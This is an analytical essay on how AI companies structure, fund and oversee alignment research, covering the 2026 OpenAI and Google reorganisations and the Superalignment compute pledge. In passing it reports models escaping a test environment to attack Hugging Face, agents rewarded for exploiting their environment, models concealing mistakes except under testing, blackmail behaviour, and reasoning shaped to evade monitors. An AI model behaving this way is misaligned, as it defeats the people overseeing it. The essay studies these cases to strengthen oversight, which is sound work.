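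The shuttle's safety staff depended for funding on the programme they were supposed to check. They also had less information and analytical capacity than the programme's engineers, so in meetings they could either approve the engineers' conclusions or argue against them from a weak position. Giving the safety staff a separate manager would have solved only part of the problem, because they would still have lacked the means to do their own analysis.

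The Board recommended an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every request to waive them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs. The Board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct authority over shuttle safety staff. The technical authority would have much more than a right to be heard, since a manager who wanted to fly with a known defect would need its permission.

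*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) proposes a structure for AI companies modelled on bodies such as the US Federal Reserve. Safety teams would report directly to the board, be protected against dismissal, and have funding that does not depend on the company's growth. Caputo's example is OpenAI in 2024, where the board relied on risk reports from a safety group appointed by the leadership it was overseeing. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) also favours direct reporting to the board, but for internal auditors.

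The Columbia report is detailed but narrow evidence. Investigators had better access to documents and witnesses than any bank study could have, so they could trace how a particular warning failed to change a decision. But they studied one organisation after a disaster, when it is easy to see which warnings mattered. We also can't tell from the shuttle's later record whether reform worked. NASA flew 22 more missions without losing a crew, but there was about a two-in-three chance of that even if the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights had continued.

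### Asking the staff

Research on nuclear power offers a way to detect trouble before an accident. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance in U.S. nuclear power operations* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) surveyed workers at nearly all American nuclear power sites on topics such as whether they felt free to raise concerns. It then compared each site's answers with measures of its performance, including unplanned reactor shutdowns.

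Nuclear sites with better survey results tended to perform better at around the same time, but the link with later performance was less clear. The timing matters because poor survey results may simply reflect workers' knowledge that their plant is having a bad year. The performance measures are also only proxies for the risk of serious nuclear accidents, which are too rare to compare across sites.

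The study did not test reporting lines, so it cannot show that one organisation chart is safer than another. But it gives some support to surveying staff as a check on the chart. If an AI company's head of safety reports to the board but its alignment researchers say privately that nothing happens when they deliver bad news, the survey is probably the better guide. Surveys stop working if managers use the scores to judge people, or if staff doubt that their answers are anonymous. Employees who hold millions of dollars in company shares may also hesitate to put damaging answers in writing.

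### Who pays for the research

Risk officers and safety engineers check other people's work, but alignment researchers also have to make discoveries. The closest evidence on organizing that kind of work concerns corporate laboratories. Argyres and Silverman (2004), in *R&D, organization structure, and the development of corporate technological knowledge*, compared large companies that ran research centrally with those that left it to their product divisions. They judged the results by how often later patents cited the companies' patents and how widely those citations spread across fields of technology.

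Central research had more influence on later inventions than research funded by divisions, and across a wider range of technologies. The evidence was mixed on whether it drew on a wider range of earlier ideas. Central research was probably more influential because a division pays for research that will improve its own products and has little reason to pay for a discovery that mainly helps other divisions or takes ten years to become useful.

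By the same logic, an alignment team that gets its budget from a product group will tend to work on that product's visible faults. Research on detecting deception in future models doesn't help current products, so it needs central funding. An assessor could ask whose budget pays for each alignment project and who can cancel it mid-year.

Reverse causation is a problem here too, because a company that already values long-term research is more likely to set up a central laboratory. Patents are also a poor measure of alignment research, much of which appears as papers, tests and changes to training, and a widely cited invention is not necessarily safe. Central funding might help capabilities researchers just as much as alignment researchers, leaving the balance between them unchanged.

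### How far the evidence applies to AI

For AI companies, nobody can yet repeat even the weaker of these studies. Suppose a good structure cuts the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1% a year. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 2,300 years of company experience with the good structure and as many without it. Ten companies would take more than four centuries to accumulate that much experience. Researchers studying banks avoided this problem by using share prices, but an AI company's share price mostly reflects expected growth, and it would leave out harm to people outside the company.

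Near misses and the planted flaws that Pistillo and colleagues propose are better substitutes because they give results within months. A company could measure how often its managers act on warnings about planted flaws, then change a reporting line and measure again. This would deal with reverse causation more convincingly than any of the bank studies did, but the result would apply only to the kinds of flaw that someone thought to plant.

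A deeper difference is that banks partly understood the risks they were controlling. In 2006 a risk officer could estimate how much a mortgage portfolio would lose if house prices fell, even though many failed to do so or failed to persuade anyone. Alignment researchers have no equivalent calculation for a highly capable model, and reporting to a more senior manager would not give them one. An independent team with a poor test could even make things worse, because people would be more likely to believe it if it wrongly cleared a misaligned model.

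The evidence therefore applies best after someone has found a problem. A team with good reason to think that a model conceals its mistakes is in much the same position as the engineers who worried about Columbia's wing. Rank, a separate budget and a route to the board should help it in much the same way. Argyres and Silverman's study is more relevant than the work on risk officers to whether the team finds the problem in the first place, but it covers inventions that companies already knew how to recognise as successes.

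## Should alignment researchers sit apart from the teams that build the models?

Alignment researchers need to be close to the people who train the models to get early access to a new model and a chance to change it. They also need some distance from those people, who have deadlines and may not welcome bad news. It is hard to have both. In 2026 OpenAI moved its safety teams closer to its model builders and Google moved one of its teams further away, and critics of both moves complained that the teams would lose independence.

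### Three places to put the researchers

A company can give its alignment researchers their own unit, with a leader who answers to the chief executive or the board. It can also place them under the head of research, alongside the people who train new models, or under an executive for legal, policy or public affairs. The table shows what tends to follow from each choice, though a company can make exceptions.

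| | Separate unit | Under the head of research | Under legal, policy or public affairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets goals | The unit's own leader | Someone who also has to deliver new models | Someone who manages the company's legal position or its relations with governments |
| Who sets the budget | The chief executive or the board | The head of research, who weighs it against capabilities research | The department's head, who weighs it against legal work or lobbying |
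| Who decides pay and promotion | The unit's own leader | Research managers, who may favour work that improves the models | Managers who may be unable to judge research |
| When the team sees a new model | When the model builders share it | During training | Often shortly before launch |
| Who hears bad news first | The unit's leader, then the chief executive or the board | A manager who shares responsibility for the launch | A manager whose job includes protecting the company's reputation |

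Suppose a new model hides its mistakes except when it detects a test. A researcher who works under the head of research might notice this halfway through training, tell the engineer at the next desk, and get the training data changed within a week. A separate unit might get the model only after training ends. Its leader can take the finding straight to the chief executive, but by then a fix means weeks of retraining and a missed launch date. A team in public affairs may find the flaw even later, and its managers will probably focus first on what to tell regulators.

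We can put this trade-off in a rough formula:

chance that research fixes a problem = chance of finding it in time × chance that the company acts on it

Whether alignment researchers should sit apart may depend on how disruptive it is to fix the problems they find. In an example with invented numbers, a team inside research finds 60% of serious problems in time and a separate unit finds 35%. If fixes cause little disruption, the company might act on 90% of findings from either group, so the team inside research gets 54% of the problems fixed and the separate unit gets about 32%. If fixes delay a launch, the company might act on only 20% of the findings from the team inside research but 60% of those from the separate unit, whose leader can go over the head of whoever wants to launch. The team inside research then gets 12% of the problems fixed and the separate unit gets 21%.

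### Which of the reorganised teams did alignment research?

News reports tend to call every team in the 2026 reorganisations a safety team, which hides large differences in what the teams did. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, described the company's groups when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against it. According to techyes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety. Their work includes building guardrails, running evaluations, writing the document on how models should behave, and investigating incidents. Only one of the groups Kolter listed is called the alignment team.

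| Team | Main work | Alignment research? | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI alignment team | Helping to train models in line with human values | Yes | Its head took charge of the other safety teams in July |
| OpenAI Safety Systems | Guardrails and evaluations | Partly | Moved under the head of alignment in July |
| OpenAI Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks from models and designing safeguards | Mostly not | Subject leads took over its work; OpenAI denies disbanding it |
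| OpenAI Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's mission | No | Dissolved by February |
| Google's AI responsibility team | Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; studying chatbots' effects on users | Mostly not | Moved to global affairs in September |

The Mission Alignment team is the easiest to misread. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI created the team in 2024 to promote the company's stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. When OpenAI dissolved the team, its seven members moved to other teams and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist. Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist* adds that the team had to keep the company's internal operations consistent with the mission.

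That work is worthwhile, and losing it may matter for other reasons, but it isn't research on making models do what people intend. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls the team the successor to Superalignment, the alignment research group that OpenAI dissolved in 2024. The two teams had similar names but did very different work, and only Superalignment's closure was a cut to alignment research.

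### OpenAI puts safety under research

OpenAI's safety teams had apparently moved closer to research before July. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* cites a report by The Information that Altman, the chief executive, handed direct oversight of safety to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, in the spring. Security went to Greg Brockman, the president.

In July Chen put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, a vice president of research, who became vice president of research and safety. Glaese was already head of alignment, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Johannes Heidecke, who had led Safety Systems since 2024, announced that he was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over on an interim basis, reporting to Glaese. Glaese reports to Chen, according to the blogger aidatumpoint in *The Safety Function Gets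 a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, so there are now at least two managers between the head of Safety Systems and the chief executive.

Chen told staff that safety work had become harder to coordinate because OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them at much shorter intervals. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, Chen argued that integration would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. According to The Next Web, critics respond that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product than one with a separate reporting line.

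Chen and the critics could both be right, because Chen is mainly talking about development and the critics about the period just before a launch. If a company releases a new model every couple of months, a check in the last fortnight comes too late to change much, so safety staff gain a lot by joining earlier. But when safety staff object to a launch, Glaese, who is also responsible for research goals, has to weigh the objection against them. Chen, one level up, has the same conflict. Holmstrom and Milgrom advised giving easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure tasks to different people, but the July merger combined both kinds in one executive's job.

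This would be more worrying if OpenAI had put a capabilities researcher in charge of its safety teams instead of Glaese, its head of alignment. The merger may have changed little for the alignment researchers, since their leader was already a vice president of research. But by mid-August, the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganisation, according to a Wired report cited in Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

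### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness within Safety Systems, at a base salary of $550,000 plus equity. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the head would work out how models could cause severe harm, test for dangerous capabilities, set risk thresholds, and determine when a model needed more safeguards or limits on its release. One person would therefore follow a risk from the first threat model to the release decision. OpenAI filled the post, and Engadget noted that the head of preparedness was still there in July.

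In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. Nobody appears to have lost a job. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, and a spokesperson told ETV Bharat that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that nobody disputes that the work is divided by subject, and that the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

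Whether anyone still has the job of considering the subjects together matters more than whether "disbanded" is the right word. Constantin thinks no single team now has a view of all the risks. OpenAI could answer that Jain does, but Jain also runs the rest of Safety Systems and so has less time for this work than a full-time head of preparedness would. Somebody has to look for risks that combine subjects. For example, a model might be fairly good at both hacking and improving AI systems without worrying either subject lead much, but the combination could be a lot more dangerous.

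Dividing the work can still make sense. Testing whether a model can help to make a pathogen takes different expertise from testing whether it can break into a network, and specialists can act faster if they work beside the people who build the safeguards in their field. Brockman defended the change as a "deeper integration" of research, safety, security and model development, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. An assessor could test this claim by asking who signs the combined risk assessment for the next major model, and how much of their week that person spends on it.

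Preparedness mostly measured what models can do, so splitting it up doesn't show that OpenAI is doing less alignment research. The split could still affect how the company uses that research, because capability tests indicate how much damage a misaligned model could cause.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's technical report on the breach is the best public evidence of how the company handled bad news internally that year. An internal team saw models reaching the open internet from their test environment in late May, and an alert in June did not stop the evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)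 also reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

Someone noticed the problem weeks in advance, so OpenAI's difficulty was at least partly in acting on the warning. If whoever noticed it lacked the authority to stop the test, that is a reason to give safety staff more independence. But OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. A team without access to the training process would have had trouble discovering that, which is a reason to keep safety staff within the teams that build the models.

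The breach is therefore poor evidence for or against the July merger, especially as the first warnings came before the merger. The timing of the Preparedness change is also hard to interpret. It looks bad because it came weeks after the breach, but it also came shortly after Chen's merger and may have continued it. A better test would be how long the next such alert takes to reach someone who can stop an evaluation. OpenAI could publish that figure without revealing anything useful to a competitor.

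### Google moves its responsibility team to global affairs

By contrast, the Wall Street Journal reported in late August that Google was moving DeepMind's AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people into global affairs, the department that runs its lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) describes the move as part of a wider reorganisation in early September.

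Staff told managers that the change would weaken their independence and let them see less of what the teams building Gemini, Google's main family of models, were doing. Some asked to move to research groups, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also reports a fear that the team would become worse at detecting threats.

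Google itself has made a good argument for keeping such teams near the models. In 2024 it moved Responsible AI teams from its research division into DeepMind so that they would be "closer to where the models are built and scaled" (*Building for our AI future*). If closeness helped then, Google should explain why the responsibility team needs less of it now.

One possible explanation is that global affairs has no launch date to meet, which may free the team from pressure to launch on time. Its managers also deal with the governments that want evidence about biological and nuclear risks, so they have a reason to want the tests done properly. But they also have to argue the company's case, so the team may come under pressure to make the company look good. A finding that Gemini gives real help with a biological weapon would be awkward for a department trying to persuade legislators that a new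 law is unnecessary.

Helen King, a Google executive, gave staff assurances about computing power, headcount and access. These are sensible promises, and Google can later show whether it kept them. But they don't determine who will choose the team's projects or decide promotions, so the team could keep all its computing power and staff and still drift towards work that is useful in policy debates.

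The team mainly tested for dangerous capabilities and studied chatbots' effects on users, so the move is not direct evidence about DeepMind's alignment researchers. A similar move would probably be worse for them, because they often need to study a model during training and change how the company trains it, whereas an outside group can run many tests for dangerous knowledge on a finished model.

### The case for integration

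Access is a large part of the case for integration. A separate team has to ask other departments for the kind of access that Anthropic's blackmail research needed, and a busy engineer can leave the request unanswered for a month even if nobody has decided to refuse it.

Integration also avoids creating an isolated team that the rest of the company can ignore. Engineers who work with alignment researchers every day learn what to look for, and are less likely to relax the way some bank managers may have after a risk officer arrived.

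Separate teams are also easy to close. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team after both of its leaders left. When Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for artificial general intelligence, resigned later in 2024, OpenAI disbanded his team too, and other departments absorbed it, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. A team built around one or two people may not survive their departure. Researchers spread across a large research organisation are less exposed to a single resignation or decision by the chief executive.

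If alignment researchers work inside the teams that build the models, a company can move them to other work one at a time, and nobody outside would notice. Journalists at least ask why when a company closes a named alignment team.

### The case for separation

A separate unit can choose its own goals, including long projects that don't help the current product. A head of research may sincerely support such a project but still postpone it whenever a rival releases something impressive.

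Time is perhaps the more practical problem. Suppose a company releases three major models a year, and each release takes six weeks of an alignment researcher's time for tests and urgent fixes. That leaves about 30 of 48 working weeks for longer research. If the company doubles its releases to six a year, only 12 weeks remain. Chen gave faster releases as a reason for integration, but they may also leave integrated researchers with little time for anything except the next launch. A company can reduce this problem by reserving part of their time for longer research, as long as it still protects that time in the month before a launch.

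Separation also helps with judging results. Researchers who spent a year on a training method will be inclined to believe it works, and so will the manager who approved it. Even if they are honest, the researchers may choose the tests they had in mind when they designed the method, which are the tests it is most likely to pass. People who had no part in the work are more likely to try other tests.

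### An internal group of critics

A company can get some of the benefits of both arrangements by leaving most alignment researchers inside research and setting up a small separate group to criticise their work. Anthropic announced such a group, the Alignment Stress-Testing team, in January 2024. The team, led by Evan Hubinger, tries to show how the company's alignment methods and evaluations could fail.

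A group set up to criticise the main team's alignment work needs the same access to models and training data as that team, but a different manager and different grounds for promotion. It could, for example, take a model that the main team believes no longer attempts blackmail and look for situations unlike the training in which the model still misbehaves. It could also train a model to have a hidden flaw and see whether the main team's tests find it. The company can record whether the main team's methods held up in each exercise.

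Keeping most alignment researchers in the research organization, with a small group outside it to check their work, seems better than putting everyone in one place or the other. Most of the work can still influence training, and the company gets a second opinion from people with no stake in the first. It also costs less than duplicating the whole alignment team. But a group of five or ten can't examine everything, so someone has to choose what it examines, and the group loses much of its value if the head of research makes that choice.

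The critics may also share the main team's blind spots, since they probably trained in the same field and read the same papers. And the company can praise them without changing anything. An assessor should ask when the critics last broke a few of the company's methods, and what the company changed afterwards. If they haven't broken any in a year, it is more likely that they are too gentle than that the methods are remarkably good.

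### Borrowing from independent agencies

Critics inside a company still work for its chief executive, who can close their group. Caputo proposes modeling safety bodies on independent government agencies to prevent this. The Federal Reserve, as Caputo described it in 2024, funds itself with interest from its own securities instead of money from Congress. Its leaders serve staggered 14-year terms, and a president can remove them only for cause, so a president can't easily replace them to get an economic boom before an election.

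Caputo applied this to OpenAI's arrangements at the time. The Preparedness team reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to pass a case on to the company's leaders and the board. The leaders then chose what to do, and the board could veto their decision. However, the chief executive appointed the advisory group after consulting the board, its membership rotated every year, and its members had no protection against removal. If Preparedness saw a danger and the advisory group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing.

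The proposal would protect members of both bodies from dismissal, fund their work separately, and have the board ratify their appointments. Caputo admits that this would slow decisions and use money that could go towards the benefits of AI. American law has also been turning against independent agencies for similar reasons. Caputo answers that a company's pursuit of profit diverges from the public good more than a government's aims do, so the protection is worth more in a company, though it wouldn't replace outside regulation.

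This protection depends on the strength of the board that provides it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him then lost their seats. Secure terms would have given an advisory group little protection after that. Caputo accepts that internal institutions might not be enough.

The plan also works better for bodies that judge risks than for teams that do research. A fund that doesn't depend on the company's growth would stay fixed as the company grew, so at a company growing as fast as Anthropic, it would buy a rapidly shrinking share of the computing power. Long appointments could also keep a research programme going after its main idea has failed. Secure appointments therefore make more sense for an advisory group or the head of an internal critics' team than for every alignment researcher.

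### What to look for after a reorganisation

A company nearly always says that a reorganisation will strengthen safety, and for the first few months nobody can prove otherwise. An assessor can record the position on the day of the announcement and compare it with the position a year later, on five points:

- budget: what the team spends on staff and computing power, and who can cut it in the middle of the year;
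- access: how long before launch the team gets each new model, and whether it can study the training data as well;
- the leader's rank: how many managers stand between the leader and the chief executive, and whether the leader also has to deliver products or capabilities research;
- the right to reach the board: whether the team can take a finding to directors without a manager's permission;
- staff: how many of the original members are still doing the same kind of work.

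Alignment researchers' right to reach the board needs to be in writing. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that Balesni had been discussing safety commitments with board members and senior executives before OpenAI dismissed him, Korbak and Wang in the autumn of 2026. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, an informal conversation with a director gives an employee no protection. It also helps if a director can follow the technical argument. That is more likely at OpenAI now that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, has appointed the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to its board.

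Staff losses have to be compared with normal turnover, because people leave every team. If 15% of a company's employees leave in an ordinary year, a team of 90 would lose about 14, and a loss of 30 would be a strong sign that something was wrong. A team of seven would lose two or more people by chance in more than a quarter of ordinary years, so a count of its departures is very weak evidence. The assessor also has to find out where people went and what work they do now. Someone who leaves Google's responsibility team for a DeepMind research group may do more alignment research than before, while someone who keeps the same job title may now spend the week preparing briefings for legislators. A full year's count will be possible in July 2027 for OpenAI's merger and in September 2027 for Google's move.

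## Does alignment research get the compute, staff and access it needs?

In 2023 OpenAI promised a large share of its computing power, or compute, to alignment research. People who worked on the project say the compute never arrived. Companies disclose so little about their spending on alignment that outsiders can't easily tell whether things have improved since then.

Compute matters because much alignment research consists of experiments on models. Researchers deliberately train flaws into models, repeat part of a model's training with one change, and run thousands of tests on the resulting models. Even a talented team could not have done Anthropic's blackmail research without compute.

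### The Superalignment pledge

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to align AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem, according to its *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). It planned to build an automated alignment researcher roughly as capable as a human one, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up that researcher's work. Leike tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

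The team lasted less than a year. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one. But about six people familiar with its work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it never received anything close to the promised amount. OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, and the company's leaders routinely rejected the team's requests for extra "flex" compute between budgets. One source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

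Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever joined the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. The first account implies that the team's budget depended on Sutskever's standing with other executives, and several sources said that nobody else on the team had enough influence to argue for its share. The second implies that OpenAI never built the pledge into its budget. Both accounts suggest that no rule reserved compute for the team.

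Sutskever announced his departure in May 2024, and Leike resigned days later. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes Leike as writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* (Holmes) reports that OpenAI said it had moved them into its wider research organisation instead of keeping them isolated.

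Former employee William Saunders later told a Senate subcommittee that the team's leaders and many key researchers resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024). Rosie Campbell, another former employee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the company would find it difficult to achieve its mission without the kind of work the team did. Under cross-examination, she also acknowledged that commercial products needed computing power, Piedmont Exedra reports.

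Kahn's sources were anonymous, and people who wanted more chips are not neutral judges of whether they got enough. But Leike and Saunders said much the same under their own names, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. The team therefore probably got much less than its members had reason to expect. Kahn's sources gave no figure for what it received, so it is hard to tell how much less.

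Most research teams want more chips than they get, so OpenAI's refusals would be easier to interpret if we knew how often it refused its capabilities teams. A low allocation in the first year also fits a plan to build an automated researcher first and scale it up later, and twenty-five people might have struggled to use a fifth of the company's compute well. But if OpenAI intended to provide most of the compute later, it could have given the team a schedule, and one of Kahn's sources said it never did. The team did not know whether to expect 20% a year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth.

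### What 20% could mean

Suppose OpenAI's chips could do 100 units of work a year at the time of the pledge, and that this capacity then tripled every year. Any other fast growth rate would lead to the same problem. The table shows the share of each year's compute that alignment research would get under four readings of the pledge.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
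| 20% of each year's compute | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 800 |
| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 80 |
| 20 units in total, spread evenly | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 20 |
| 20 units in total, 17 of them in the last year | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 20 |

The most generous reading provides 40 times as much compute as the least generous. The words "secured to date" rule out the first row, because they fix the base in July 2023, but they don't show which of the other readings OpenAI meant. If it meant 20 units in total, it could provide no compute until the fourth year, which ends in July 2027, and then keep the whole promise by using all its chips for less than three days. "Secured" is ambiguous too, since it could include chips OpenAI had ordered but not received.

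OpenAI has grown a lot since 2023. It has committed to spending roughly $1.4 trillion over eight years, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren. A share of its 2023 compute is therefore a much smaller promise than it sounded at the time.

The share of compute matters as well as the amount, because experiments on the newest models need more compute as the models grow. If the compute needed for an experiment also tripled each year, 20 units that were enough for 100 experiments in 2023 would be enough for about four in 2026. Researchers can avoid some of this increase by using smaller models, and OpenAI noted in its 2023 announcement that many alignment problems could be studied on the models available then. The share matters most for problems that appear only in the largest models.

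The meaning of the pledge became less clear in 2024. Five senators wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI still planned to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research and, if not, what the actual percentage was (U.S. Senate, 2024). OpenAI replied that it would keep its promise (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). Altman then posted that the company was committed to allocating at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company" (NDTV).

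Altman's version left out "secured to date", which made the promise sound larger, but it also covered all safety work, so the promise was easier to keep. The original announcement said OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, so the compute was probably never meant for the Superalignment team alone. But the compute was meant for superintelligence alignment, and the announcement described making current products such as ChatGPT safer as separate, existing work.

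A company could use 3% of its compute on aligning future models, 9% on training its current products to refuse harmful requests, and 8% on watching for misuse. It would meet a 20% target for safety efforts, but only 3% would go to the problem that OpenAI named in 2023.

### A pledge that someone could check

A checkable pledge has to settle four things:

- the denominator: whether the percentage applies to all the company's compute or only part of it, on what date, and in what unit;
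- the period: how much the company will provide in each quarter or year, and whether it can postpone any of it;
- what counts: which kinds of work qualify, with separate figures for alignment research, product safety, tests for dangerous capabilities, and monitoring;
- who verifies: which outside body sees the records, and whether it can publish what it finds without the company's approval.

OpenAI's 2023 announcement partly covered the first three and did not mention the fourth. A better version might read: "In every quarter of 2027, alignment research will receive at least 8% of all the compute we use, measured in chip-hours and adjusted for chip speed. An outside auditor will publish the result within 60 days." The 8% is only an example, since nobody knows the right share.

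Adjusting for chip speed prevents a company from meeting the target with old chips that nobody else wants. Measuring compute used, rather than compute offered, prevents it from counting chip time offered at hours or on terms that make it useless to alignment researchers. But measuring use can also encourage waste, because a team about to miss its target can run pointless experiments. An auditor would have to look at some of the experiments as well as the total compute used.

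An auditor with access should be able to verify the reported share of compute fairly easily. The software that assigns chips to jobs on large computing clusters typically logs who started each job, how many chips it used and for how long. The auditor could take a random sample of jobs labelled as alignment research, ask the researchers what each one was for, and correct the total for wrong labels. If 30 of 200 equally large jobs were product work, a reported 8% would become about 6.8%. The auditor would also need to sample jobs with other labels, in case the company had undercounted.

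Some jobs will be hard to classify. For example, training a model to follow instructions more accurately makes it both better aligned and more useful, so a company could reasonably count it either way. Publishing the rules for such cases and keeping them the same from year to year matters more than getting every case right. Otherwise alignment's share can rise just because the company changed its labels.

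The auditor should also look at refusals, because alignment's share of compute doesn't show what the company turned down. If a company grants 40% of alignment researchers' requests for extra compute and 45% of capabilities researchers' requests, chips are scarce for everyone. If it grants 40% and 85%, alignment research has lower priority, unless its proposals were much worse. Reading a few of the rejected proposals would help the auditor judge whether they were. This check would have been especially useful for Superalignment, where the dispute was largely about rejected requests.

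### What companies disclose now

Companies publish very little about how many of their staff do alignment research. For its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies to describe their technical safety teams, distinguish immediate product safety from longer-term research, and give the approximate number of full-time technical staff in each team. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai answered the survey.

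In the survey, only Z.ai gave a headcount, "10+", and it was for a team that works on immediate product safety, not alignment research. OpenAI listed areas such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and work against deception, and Anthropic and Meta also named teams.

Z.ai shouldn't be marked down for reporting a small number, because that is more useful to an assessor than no number. The companies that gave no number may have innocent reasons, since people move between teams and some split their time, but the survey avoided most of that difficulty. It called for only approximate figures, and its instructions were to count each person once, by their main team.

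Even an exact headcount would not show how experienced the researchers are. Fortune (2024) lists OpenAI cofounder John Schulman among the researchers on the safety of future systems who left the company that year. Replacing someone that senior with a new graduate would leave the headcount unchanged. A company can also raise its headcount by renaming teams. An assessor should therefore ask for figures in the same categories every year, including the number of experienced researchers in each.

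Figures for money and compute are easier to find, but most of them don't measure what alignment research receives. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing capacity in 2025 and more than that in the first half of 2026, according to reporting on its securities filing that Mowshowitz quotes. One percent of its compute spending in that half-year was more than $73 million, so even a small share could pay for a lot of research. To calculate alignment's share of these totals, an assessor also needs to know how much went to alignment. The company could publish that share as a single percentage without telling rivals what the researchers are studying.

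The OpenAI Foundation committed in March 2026 to investing at least $1 billion within a year. OpenAI cited this in its answers to the Future of Life Institute. The money is the first part of a $25 billion commitment that covers health as well as "AI resilience", which includes independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research. Some of the money may pay for valuable alignment research outside the company, but we can't infer from the commitment what OpenAI's own alignment researchers get.

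In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (the compute for running models) that it monitors. This figure is easy to confuse with the 20% in the 2023 pledge. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the system covers OpenAI's riskiest work and that the company says it will not pass the cost on to customers. If the monitored inference used 30% of OpenAI's compute (an invented figure), monitoring would use another 6%.

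That expense is evidence that OpenAI will pay for safety, but most of it goes to running a safeguard. Designing a monitor that can catch a deceptive model is alignment research, whereas running the monitor on every job is closer to routine security work. Under Altman's 2024 wording, OpenAI could presumably count both towards its 20%.

Google has disclosed even less. Its assurances about computing power cover only the responsibility team it moved in 2026, which mostly does other work, so they don't show what share of Google's computing power goes to alignment research either.

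### Models, training records and engineers

Compute is of limited use to alignment researchers who cannot access the newest model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when some staff began using an unreleased model built to work for long periods, it failed in ways that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's alignment, and added monitoring before restoring limited access. Researchers who had to wait for the public release could not have contributed to this work.

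Alignment researchers also need training records, which show what data a model learned from and what behaviour the training rewarded. If training penalises reasoning that looks bad, a model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning and misbehave anyway, which would undermine OpenAI's main method of watching for misalignment. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI said it had accidentally graded reasoning to a limited extent while training some of its released models. It fixed the faulty rewards and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become harder to monitor. Someone who could inspect the rewards had a good chance of finding the mistake, which tests on the finished models might never have revealed.

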